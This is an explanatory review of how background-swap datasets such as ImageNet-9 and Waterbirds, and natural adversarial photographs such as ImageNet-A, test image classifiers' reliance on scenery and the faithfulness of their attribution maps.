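# Background swaps and natural adversarial examples as tests of image classifiers and their explanations

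## Object, background and what an explanation claims

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "fireboat" or "tench" (a freshwater fish). A classifier can reach the right label for a poor reason. If most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass, the grass may be enough to produce the answer "cow", and the classifier may then mislabel a cow on a beach. Researchers look for such failures with two kinds of test image. A background swap is an image edited to keep the object and replace its surroundings, as in the dataset ImageNet-9. A natural adversarial example is an unedited photograph that people label easily, collected because classifiers get it wrong, as in the dataset ImageNet-A. In this literature, the foreground means the pixels of the labelled object, and the background means all the other pixels.

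The same images can also test explanations of a classifier's decisions. Many tools produce such explanations, often by colouring the parts of the photograph that mattered to the decision, and these explanations can be wrong. An explanation is correct if it correctly shows what the classifier relied on, even if that was not the object. An explanation can also be wrong when the classifier did rely on the object.

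### Why a classifier learns the grass

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe a common design, the convolutional network. Each layer slides small learned filters over the output of the layer before it and sets negative results to zero. The top layers combine what remains into one score per class, and a last step, the softmax, turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

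$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which that answer is correct. Training uses labelled photographs (1.3 million in 1,000 classes for Zeiler and Fergus) and adjusts the filters step by step to raise the probability of the correct label. A label such as "cow" applies to the whole photograph and does not mark which pixels show the cow.

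A classifier therefore learns any pattern that helps to predict the label. In the standard illustration, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), a network trained on pictures of cows on green pasture and camels in the desert can lower its training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. This is a thought experiment, though later writers sometimes retell it as a result. The photographs behind it come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), for which Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran three pictures of cows through ClarifAI, a commercial tagging service. The service labelled the cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For the two pictures taken by the sea, "cow" was not among the top five labels.

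The main experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence than the three pictures. Beery and colleagues trained a network on photographs from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, at ten sites in the American Southwest. Its top-1 error was 19.06% on new photographs from those sites and 41.04% on photographs from nine sites absent from the training data. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the error still more than doubled at the new sites with most of the scenery gone. But new sites also differ in lighting and often in camera, so the experiment shows that the setting matters without isolating the effect of the background, which is the reason to edit images instead.

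An ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem, because its images come from the same source as the training images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy network that sorts stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location. A rule based on shape would have scored just as well on the first test, so the two rules can only be told apart under a distribution shift, a difference between the images used for training and those used for testing.

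### When the background is fair evidence

People use context too. They recognise objects faster in expected surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues note, although missing context impairs them much less than it impairs networks. A classifier that uses the background is therefore not necessarily flawed, and calling a cue spurious requires justification.

Researchers give several reasons for calling a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and sorted their reasons for objecting to a correlation. The most common, in 126 papers, was that it would not generalize to new data; 104 papers called it irrelevant to the task, 80 harmful, and 53 unlike what a human would use. Only 12 relied on the statistician's definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness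 depends on what the developer wants. Their example is a photograph of a person holding up a tench, taken from ImageNet, the large labelled collection behind much of this research. ImageNet has labels for "tench" and "scuba diver" but none for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant, although the person would also matter to somebody sorting holiday pictures.

A cruder test is useful in practice. *SpurLens* (2025), a method for finding spurious cues in models that handle both images and text, uses a language model to answer four questions about each candidate cue: whether it can exist without the object, whether it is part of the object, whether it almost always appears with the object, and whether the object almost always appears with it. A cue counts as spurious if the first answer is yes and the other three are no. Grass meets this test for cows, but railway track would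 probably fail it for trains, since nearly every train stands on track. The filter therefore discards the cues that training most strongly rewards a classifier for learning, which is a weakness.

How strongly a cue affects the classifier also matters. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reserves the word "harmful" for a cue that triggers the label without the object present. A bird feeder does this for "hummingbird", and the cue is strong enough that photographs of bees on a feeder also get that label. In the datasets discussed here, the task is by definition to name the labelled object. A classifier that changes its answer when only the scenery changes has therefore relied on a spurious cue, meaning a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means.

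### What an explanation consists of

Most of the explanations under test are attribution maps, also called saliency or relevance maps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution narrowly as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per input feature. For a photograph, these contributions form a heatmap. Such maps are post hoc, meaning that they come from a trained classifier and leave it unchanged.

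The gradient map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, is the simplest. It takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so that a pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would move the score a lot. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works further up the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions in a grid, uses that average as the grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

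$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The Grad-CAM map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper. The averaging also discards information about position. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) argues that the map may therefore highlight places the network did not use.

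Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion, which needs no gradients, to find out whether a network locates the object or is "just using the surrounding context". They slid a gray square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but left a ball in view, the top label became "tennis ball".

Other explanations are built into the classifier as a step in its computation. A classifier with a mask selects a region of the image and computes the label from that region, though the selection may depend on the rest of the image. A concept-based classifier predicts named attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and derives the species from them, but a score for "webbed feet" could come from the water around the bird. An explanation can also consist of training images that the classifier treats as similar to the new one.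 The viewer then has to work out what the images have in common.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, contains the best-known demonstration that an explanation can expose a background cue. LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, grays out random sets of patches and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, making the altered photographs closest to the original count most. The patches with the largest positive weights in this model form the explanation.

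Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple model on features from an existing network. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct, but a wolf without snow was misclassified as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same ten images.

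| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but there was no comparison group that just looked at the ten images twice, and the two errors already gave a strong hint. More importantly, the researchers had planted the snow and checked that it drove the output, so they knew in advance that an explanation highlighting snow was correct. Nobody has that knowledge about a downloaded classifier.

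### A heatmap on the object can be wrong

Localization is the degree to which a map falls on the labelled object. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what drives the classifier's output. A map can be well localized but unfaithful. If LIME had highlighted the husky's face, for example, the picture would have looked more reassuring, but it would have been false because the classifier relied on the snow in the background.

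| | Explanation points to the object | Explanation points to the background |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier uses the object** | Faithful: a sound classifier, correctly described | Misleading: a false alarm |
| **Classifier uses the background** | Misleading: the shortcut stays hidden | Faithful: the shortcut comes to light |

The husky experiment belongs in the bottom-right cell. The bottom-left cell is the dangerous one because users can't tell it from the top-left cell. In both, they see a correct label and a heatmap that highlights the animal. Real classifiers usually use both object and background, so most fall between these extremes.

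Localization is easy to measure, which helps explain why people confuse it with faithfulness. Simonyan and colleagues expected the most influential pixels to "correspond to the object location", and used their maps to enter a contest for drawing boxes around objects. Selvaraju and colleagues scored Grad-CAM on the same kind of task, and also on the "pointing game", which counts how often the map's hottest point lands on the object. They were right to test faithfulness separately, because if a classifier relies on snow in the background, a faithful map will highlight the snow and score poorly on the pointing game.

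Measuring faithfulness is harder. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested explanation maps for a classifier of breast MRI scans. They deleted patches in the order each map ranked them and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. Most class-specific maps highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their scores differed widely. The scores also depended on how the patches were removed. When the researchers removed patches from the network's internal computation, Grad-CAM did far better than a random order, and better than HiResCAM, the method designed to fix it. When they painted the patches black, no method did much better than random. These results come from one medical model with 57% accuracy, but they are a good reason to prefer a test in which the altered image still looks like a photograph.

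### Comparing the explanation with a measured effect

A background swap supplies one. Write $f(o,b)$ for the classifier's output for the true class on an image with object $o$ and background $b$. Swap in another background $b'$, and the background effect is

$$\Delta = f(o,b) - f(o,b')$$

An explanation that gives the background no weight implies that $\Delta$ will be near zero, while one that gives it heavy weight implies that some other background would change the output.

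In an example with invented numbers, classifier A gives "cow" a probability of 0.92 on pasture and 0.35 for the same cow on a beach, so $\Delta$ is 0.57. Classifier B gives 0.92 and 0.90, so $\Delta$ is 0.02. A heatmap method produces the same map for both, with all the heat on the cow. Nobody could tell A from B using the pasture photograph alone. The swap shows that the map is right about B and badly wrong about A. If all the heat had been on the grass, the map would have been a false alarm for B.

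The comparison has to use the same output that the explanation describes. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that "cow" scores 4 on both backgrounds, while "sea lion" scores 1 on pasture and 4 on the beach. With only these two classes, the softmax gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 on pasture and 0.50 on the beach. The probability drops by 0.45 although the score for "cow" does not change. Grad-CAM explains the score before the softmax, so a map with no heat on the pasture would be correct. A tester who looked only at probabilities would wrongly reject it.

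An explanation can give the background zero weight even when the classifier's output depends on it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the output for this input and the output for some baseline, often a black image. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, work this way. The paper proves that for such methods, a zero attribution does not in general mean that the output is insensitive to the feature. For example, if a cow gets the same score on black surroundings as on pasture, the pasture can get zero weight even though a beach would lower the score. The attribution may be correct as a comparison with the baseline, but a user who concludes from it that the classifier ignores the background is wrong, and swapping in the beach would reveal the error. The paper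 recommends running the model repeatedly on altered inputs when the aim is to learn how it responds.

A drop in accuracy under a distribution shift is evidence about the classifier. Accuracy is calculated without using any explanation, and an explanation method is not faithful just because the classifier it describes did well. This is clearest with natural adversarial examples, because each is a single photograph with no counterpart on another background, and an error on it does not by itself show which pixels caused the error. Testing an explanation requires comparing what it implies with an effect that researchers have measured or planted.

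In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) checked what their networks relied on before testing heatmaps of them. They pasted ten kinds of object onto ten kinds of scene to make 100,000 images, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's stayed at 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with gray, the object network kept 93.1% accuracy and the scene network fell to 9.8%. Nobody knows exactly how much weight a heatmap should give a dog in a bamboo forest, so they tested a weaker requirement, that the dog should get more weight for the object network than for the scene network. They also checked whether, for the scene network, the dog got less weight than the patch of forest it covered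 got when the dog was absent. Some methods were much more likely than others to highlight the dog when it did not matter, and the best method depended on the measure.

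## ImageNet-9 and the same object on a different background

Yang and Kim trained their networks on images made by pasting objects onto backgrounds. ImageNet-9 uses such images to test classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built it from ImageNet to find out how much these classifiers depend on backgrounds. It has nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each merges many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes (116 for dog, 16 for fish), because too few images had the annotations needed to keep the narrow classes. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, for a total of 4,050 test images.

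To separate object from background, Xiao and colleagues started from ImageNet's bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark where an object is. A box is good enough for deleting an object, but cutting along it to keep the object would bring a good deal of scenery along. For that job they used GrabCut, an algorithm that estimates the object's outline. They kept only images with exactly one box. They also went through the test set by hand and threw out cut-outs that missed the object or retained a lot of the old background. Each remaining image exists in eight versions:

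| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Box filled with black | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Box covered by a repeated strip of background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Outline filled with black | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Kept | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Kept | From an image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Kept | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Kept | From the next class in a fixed order |

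The three Mixed versions take their new backgrounds from Only-BG-T, so a strip of scenery already covers the object that used to be there.

### The background gap

The obvious way to measure the background's effect is to compare accuracy on Original and Mixed-Rand. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained on ImageNet, classifies 96.2% of the Original images correctly and 76.3% of the Mixed-Rand images, a drop of 19.9 points. But GrabCut leaves rough edges and sometimes a rim of the old background, which may cause errors even in a classifier that ignores scenery.

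Mixed-Same is the control for this. Its images went through the same cutting and pasting, and differ from Mixed-Rand only in that the new background still fits the label. Xiao and colleagues therefore define the background gap as the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{background gap} = A_{\text{Mixed-Same}} - A_{\text{Mixed-Rand}}$$

They computed it for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and for one trained on IN-9L, an enlarged training set with only the nine broad classes.

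| ResNet-50 trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| The nine classes (IN-9L) | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

From Original to Mixed-Rand, the two networks lose almost the same amount, 19.9 and 20.7 points. Most of the ImageNet network's loss occurs even when the new background belongs to the right class, while most of the nine-class network's loss comes from the change of class. Without the control, the two networks would look equally dependent on the background.

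The Mixed-Same control is slightly too loose, though, because "bird" merges 52 ImageNet classes, so a seabird pasted into a forest can count as a same-class swap. Some of the 13.9 points that the ImageNet network loses between Original and Mixed-Same may therefore come from the change of scenery, and the gap excludes those points. The gap is also an average over thousands of images. The background may determine the prediction for one image and have no effect on another, so the gap can't show whether a heatmap for a particular photograph is right. With 4,050 test images, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a one-point difference between two classifiers' gaps means little.

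Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons why training on ImageNet gives a smaller gap, but left the question open. Telling 144 narrow classes apart might make a network focus more on the object than telling nine broad ones apart, but training on the narrow classes shrank the gap by only 2.3 points. Training on more images of the nine classes made no noticeable difference.

### Backgrounds alone, and the worst background

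Networks can also learn to classify with no object in view. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on the background-only versions, and these networks labelled about 40 to 50% of the original images correctly, compared with 11% by guessing. The size of the covered box contributes to this because it is a clue to the class, and a network trained on objects against black still reached about 23% on background-only images. The silhouettes in No-FG are a stronger clue. The nine-class ResNet-50 scored 55.8% on them, against 34.0% when a black rectangle hid the shape. These two clues explain only part of the result, since the scores on backgrounds remain far above what box size alone supports.

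Another experiment tested each object against many backgrounds to find the most damaging one. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the classifier answer with the background's class instead of the object's. (The figure is "up to 88%" in the abstract of Xiao and colleagues' 2021 ICLR conference paper.) The most effective insect background made the classifier label up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. These are worst-case figures, so they are weak evidence of how often a classifier would fail on backgrounds not chosen to fool it.

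The paper's most quotable figure, that about 35% of images need their background to be classified correctly, should also be treated with the most caution. It is the share of images that the network gets right in Original and wrong in Mixed-Rand, so it lacks the control that makes the background gap convincing. The network was also trained on the smaller version of the nine-class set, and its accuracy falls from 86.0% on Original to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, where the background's class is unchanged. Some of the 35% surely failed because of the cutting and pasting.

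Among the networks that Xiao and colleagues compared, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying backgrounds alone, yet they tended to have smaller background gaps. *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020), a concurrent study, found the same pattern in 32 networks. When the object was painted white, accuracy over 1,000 classes was 0.89% for a small network and 5.88% for the strongest one. When the object was kept and the background was replaced with white or a texture, stronger networks lost less accuracy. The two findings are compatible if a stronger network extracts more information from every part of the picture but relies on the object when the object and background suggest different classes. The background could then contribute to such a network's score without being able to change the predicted class.

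### Training on shuffled backgrounds

If a network learns backgrounds because they predict the label, it should not learn them from training images where they don't. Xiao and colleagues tested this by comparing a ResNet-50 trained on Mixed-Rand, where the background carries no information about the class, with one trained on Original.

| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Only-BG-T |
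|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 14.6% |

Training on collages removes the background gap, and accuracy on backgrounds alone drops nearly to chance. Accuracy also falls by 12.7 points on unedited photographs, where the background would have helped. Some of that drop may come from training on collages and testing on real pictures. Later papers build on the idea, including *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which uses a second network to separate object from background before the swap.

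These two networks would make a good test of explanations, because their accuracies show that one uses the background and the other hardly does. Xiao and colleagues compared saliency maps of the two and report that the maps for the Mixed-Rand network highlight more of the object. This finding agrees with the accuracies, but it rests on two example images, without a score or a count, which is too little evidence to validate saliency maps.

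### Building the correlation into training

Mixed-Next places every object of one class on backgrounds from one particular other class, so the background predicts the object's class perfectly even though the two don't match. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained on these images scored 78.1% on Mixed-Next but 48.5% on Mixed-Same, where object and background do match. The network had learned the mismatched pairings, and its accuracy fell when they no longer held.

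In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created Waterbirds, a dataset that uses this design with more natural pairings. They took bird photographs from a collection in which annotators had outlined every bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, "waterbirds" and all other species "landbirds". They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from another collection, showing either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest).

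In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images to measure accuracy on the combinations that are rare in training.

The average is a poor summary here. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four combinations of bird and background by how common they are in training, so a classifier that ignored the bird and looked only for water would score 95%. They therefore also report the worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations:

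$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{y,\,b} A(y,b)$$

where $y$ is the kind of bird and $b$ the kind of background. The classifier that looks only for water would score zero on this measure.

A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% on its worst group. After a single pass through the training data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, very close to what the water rule alone would give, which suggests that the network learned the background first and the birds later. Sagawa and colleagues then trained with group DRO, which minimizes the error on the worst group instead of the average error. With the usual training settings, this raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%. When they also kept the network from fitting the training images perfectly, it reached about 85%. Group DRO requires a background label for every training image. It was no longer the best option by 2025,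 when Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues found in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* that simply fine-tuning DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, beat the earlier methods designed for such data.

ImageNet-9 swaps backgrounds only at test time, so it shows what a classifier learned from unaltered photographs. Waterbirds shows what happens when researchers choose how strongly bird and background are correlated in training. All Waterbirds images are collages, in training and in testing, so the main thing that changes at test time is the combination of bird and background. However, the share of training birds placed on matching backgrounds, 95%, is arbitrary, and a worst-group accuracy of 60% doesn't estimate how well a bird classifier trained on real photographs would do.

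### Edges, leftovers and odd scenes

One objection to any background-swap test is that the rough edges of the cut-out object could themselves cause errors. Mixed-Same controls for this only if the edges reduce accuracy equally on every background, and a rim of old grass might stand out more on snow than on another lawn.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested this more directly. Li pasted objects with eight different labels onto eight kinds of background and used 20 classifiers to find the pairing of objects with backgrounds that lowered accuracy most, which included airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Li then measured the effect of this pairing on new photographs with other classifiers. As a control, Li also pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by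 more than 8 in 800. For the 14 classifiers that passed, accuracy was 50.3% with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one. Blurring the edges of the cut-outs, or shaving a pixel off them, changed this difference by only a few tenths of a point. Edges are therefore a poor explanation for the difference, although they may well contribute to the low accuracy on both kinds of pairing.

Objects left in the background are harder to dismiss as a cause of the gap. A bounding box may miss part of the object, and a second object may have no box at all. Sehwag and colleagues mention pictures of ants in which some of the ants have no box. If a dog's ear remains in a background, it makes a dog pasted there in Mixed-Same easier to classify and a fish pasted there in Mixed-Rand harder, and both effects widen the gap. Xiao and colleagues removed background-only test images that still showed an object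 of the class, which should catch the obvious cases. Li avoided the problem by using only patches of a single material, such as sky or grass, with no annotated object in them. Li still found a drop, so leftover objects can't explain the whole effect, but nobody has measured how much of the ImageNet-9 gap they cause.

Then there is the complaint that the scenes are absurd. A classifier that fails on a truck at sea has failed at something it may never have to do. Li's data partly answer this. The most damaging combination was an airplane in front of a building, and buildings appear in 37% of the airplane photographs in Li's source collection. *How Far Is Too Far?* gives a fuller answer by varying the mismatch gradually. In it, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) describe ImageNet-OOC1k, a dataset that combines objects from 918 ImageNet classes with 1,137 backgrounds from which software has removed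 the original object. To order the combinations, they used the vector of weights $u_i$ that a trained classifier's last layer holds for each class $i$, and defined the distance between two classes as

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

averaged, after rescaling, over ten classifiers. As the object's class moved away from the class the background came from, accuracy fell steadily in all 35 models they tested, by 9 to 19 points from the nearest pairs to the farthest. Even the nearest pairs are collages, so pasting does not explain the fall, and it persisted when Bersch and colleagues controlled for breaks at the object's edge.

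However, the distance measure comes from classifiers themselves, and distances based on word meanings or a dictionary's hierarchy gave different curves. For a minority of backgrounds, more often rooms and other human settings than natural ones, accuracy also rose with distance. Still, the steady decline in accuracy from mild mismatches to wild ones is hard to reconcile with the view that only absurd scenes cause errors. Background swaps are a reasonable way to find out what a classifier depends on, but not to estimate how often it will be wrong in practice.

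The nine broad classes also draw criticism because they hide cases where a background swap makes a model mistake one dog breed for another. Piekarek and Szyc (2025) kept ImageNet's narrow classes in *ImageNet-BG*. They placed objects on photographs of real scenes and textures, and on plain or noisy backgrounds, and had annotators rate how well each class survived the transfer. These ratings are very important for interpreting the results. Accuracy on maypoles fell from 98.4% to 10.2% on real backgrounds, but the annotators had rated the maypole cut-outs poorly. The table shows the accuracy loss on real backgrounds for three of the 13 models, over all classes and over the best-rated ones.

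| Model | Loss, all classes | Loss, best-rated classes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V3 | 24.3 points | 19.0 points |
| ResNet-152 | 14.2 points | 9.3 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | 9.5 points | 4.9 points |

Objects that are hard to recognize once cut out can account for a good part of the apparent dependence on backgrounds in such a dataset, but a good part remains even when the cutouts are recognizable. The comparison is with unedited photographs and has no equivalent of Mixed-Same, so even the smaller losses include the effect of pasting. For the best-rated classes, Piekarek and Szyc found that ConvNeXt-L lost only 1.6 points on plain or noisy backgrounds. The larger loss on real scenes suggests that a competing scene lowers accuracy beyond the effect of removing the familiar one. Accuracy rose for some classes, including hooks, where it went from 35.9% to 44.7%, probably because ordinary photographs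 of hooks contain many other things.

Text-to-image models can avoid the collage look by generating a new background around an object, either from a written description or by searching for a scene that misleads the classifier. But these models learn which things tend to appear together, so a more natural-looking background may also contain more clues to the object. Xiao and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2020. They filled the hole left by an object with a plain tiled strip rather than use a learned method, which they said might fill a gap in a picture of a flower with an insect.

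### Gaps of newer classifiers

The 2020 figures are out of date, but the gap has not closed. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured a gap of 4.1 points for RepLKNet, a convolutional network with unusually large filters, and 6.8 for a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Aniraj and colleagues report 5.3 points for the large version of DINOv2 and 2.4 for iFAM, their own classifier, which discards the background before assigning a label.

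*LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of pretraining an image network on pictures with captions, each followed by training a simple classifier on ImageNet-9's nine classes. The gaps run from 11.1 to 12.1 points, just below the range of 12.6 to 22.0 points for the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes in 2020.

| Classifier | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap (points) | Source |
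|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | Xiao and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, trained on nine classes | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | Xiao and colleagues |
| BiT | 81.2% | 76.6% | 4.6 | Chen and colleagues |
| RepLKNet | 92.3% | 88.2% | 4.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| DINOv2, large | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 | Aniraj and colleagues |
| iFAM | 93.5% | 91.1% | 2.4 | Aniraj and colleagues |
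| SigLIP pretraining | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 | *LeVLJEPA* |
| LeVLJEPA pretraining | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 | *LeVLJEPA* |

The rows differ in training data as well as design, so they don't form a ranking of architectures. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) uses the same images to audit 72 classifiers, which allows a broader comparison.

The last two rows show why the control is still needed. LeVLJEPA has no advantage over SigLIP on the background gap, although it loses less between Original and Mixed-Rand (17.2 points against 18.1), which the paper cites as a sign of lower sensitivity to the background.

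A small gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model is accurate. Chen and colleagues tested BiT, an older convolutional network, alongside a ResNet-50. BiT had the smaller gap, 4.6 points compared with 7.3, but got fewer Mixed-Rand images right. Its gap was small partly because it did badly on Mixed-Same.

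## ImageNet-A and unedited photographs that classifiers get wrong

Editing may cause some of the errors that classifiers make on background swaps. ImageNet-A rules this out because its 7,500 photographs are unedited. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected them for *Natural Adversarial Examples* by looking for pictures that people can label but a standard classifier gets wrong. An "adversarial example" usually means an image that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for people to notice. The photographs in ImageNet-A are adversarial only because of how Hendrycks and colleagues selected them, so readers need to know the selection method to make sense of a score on the dataset.

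### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues began with 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that any confusion among them would be a serious error, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a forgivable one, like mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They left out rare classes, overlapping ones such as "bee" and "bee house", and classes that often form the background of a picture, such as "valley", though they kept "cliff" and "volcano".

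They then downloaded photographs of these classes from iNaturalist (a site where users post and identify wildlife) and Flickr, and through the search engine DuckDuckGo, relying on users' labels and tags. ImageNet's own test set was too small, because the next step would have removed every image of some classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 networks. One had received extra training on the 200 classes. The other was an ordinary 1,000-class network, of which they used only the 200 relevant outputs. Both networks classified ten crops of each photograph. A photograph was kept only if both networks misclassified all ten crops and neither gave the correct class a probability above 15%.

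Classifiers made some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats and lynxes, on many of these photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore made a shortlist that included each confusion at most 15 times. Graduate students who had memorized the classes then went through the shortlist and picked clear pictures that showed only one class.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" started with 81,413 dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist. The filter left 8,925, or about one in nine, on which the two networks had failed completely. The limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452. The students picked 80 for the dataset, about one in a thousand of the original photographs, though they could have picked hundreds more.

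A companion dataset, ImageNet-O, consists of 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. It tests whether a classifier is less confident when the object is unfamiliar. None of the 1,000 labels is correct for these pictures, so they can't show whether a classifier recognizes an object away from its usual surroundings.

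### Errors that classifiers share

DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that was not used to filter the images, labelled about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of normal ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues put their graduate students' accuracy on ImageNet-A at roughly 90%.

In the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Basart (2021), one of the dataset's creators, says that the examples "transfer" to a new model if it does not do significantly better than the model used for filtering. By this standard, the examples transferred almost completely to AlexNet (1.8% accuracy), VGG-16 (2.6%) and a newly trained ResNet-50 (2.2%). They transferred less well to larger or newer designs such as ResNet-152 (6.1%) and DeiT-base, a vision transformer (28.2%).

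Most attempts to improve the ResNet-50 achieved little. Training it to resist small pixel changes lowered its score to 1.7%. The best of several ways of distorting or mixing the training images gave 7.3%, and pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images gave 11.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained the network on 80% of ImageNet-A, and its accuracy on the other 20% stayed below 2%. That training set had only about 30 images per class, but even this might have helped if most of the errors had one simple cause.

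The low scores are easy to misread, though. Leaving aside the later steps of the selection, the accuracy of a model $M$ on photographs that a filter $F$ got wrong is

$$A_M = P(M \text{ right} \mid F \text{ wrong})$$

Suppose $M$ and $F$ each get 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong. If they share 95 of these errors, $M$ scores 5% on the filtered set. If they share only 40, $M$ scores 60%. Its accuracy on all 1,000 photographs is 90% in both cases. DenseNet-121's 2% therefore means it repeats nearly all of ResNet-50's mistakes. This is an interesting finding about two different designs trained on the same data, but it doesn't mean DenseNet-121 fails on 98% of difficult photographs.

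Small differences between very low scores mean very little for the same reason. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) plots models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. The curve bends exactly at the accuracy of ResNet-50, and the paper attributes this bend mostly to the filtering. AlexNet, from 2012, is far less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, but their ImageNet-A scores differ by only 0.4 points. If a training method lowers a ResNet-50's score from 2.2% to 1.7%, it may have made the model less robust, or it may just have made its errors more like those of the model used for filtering.

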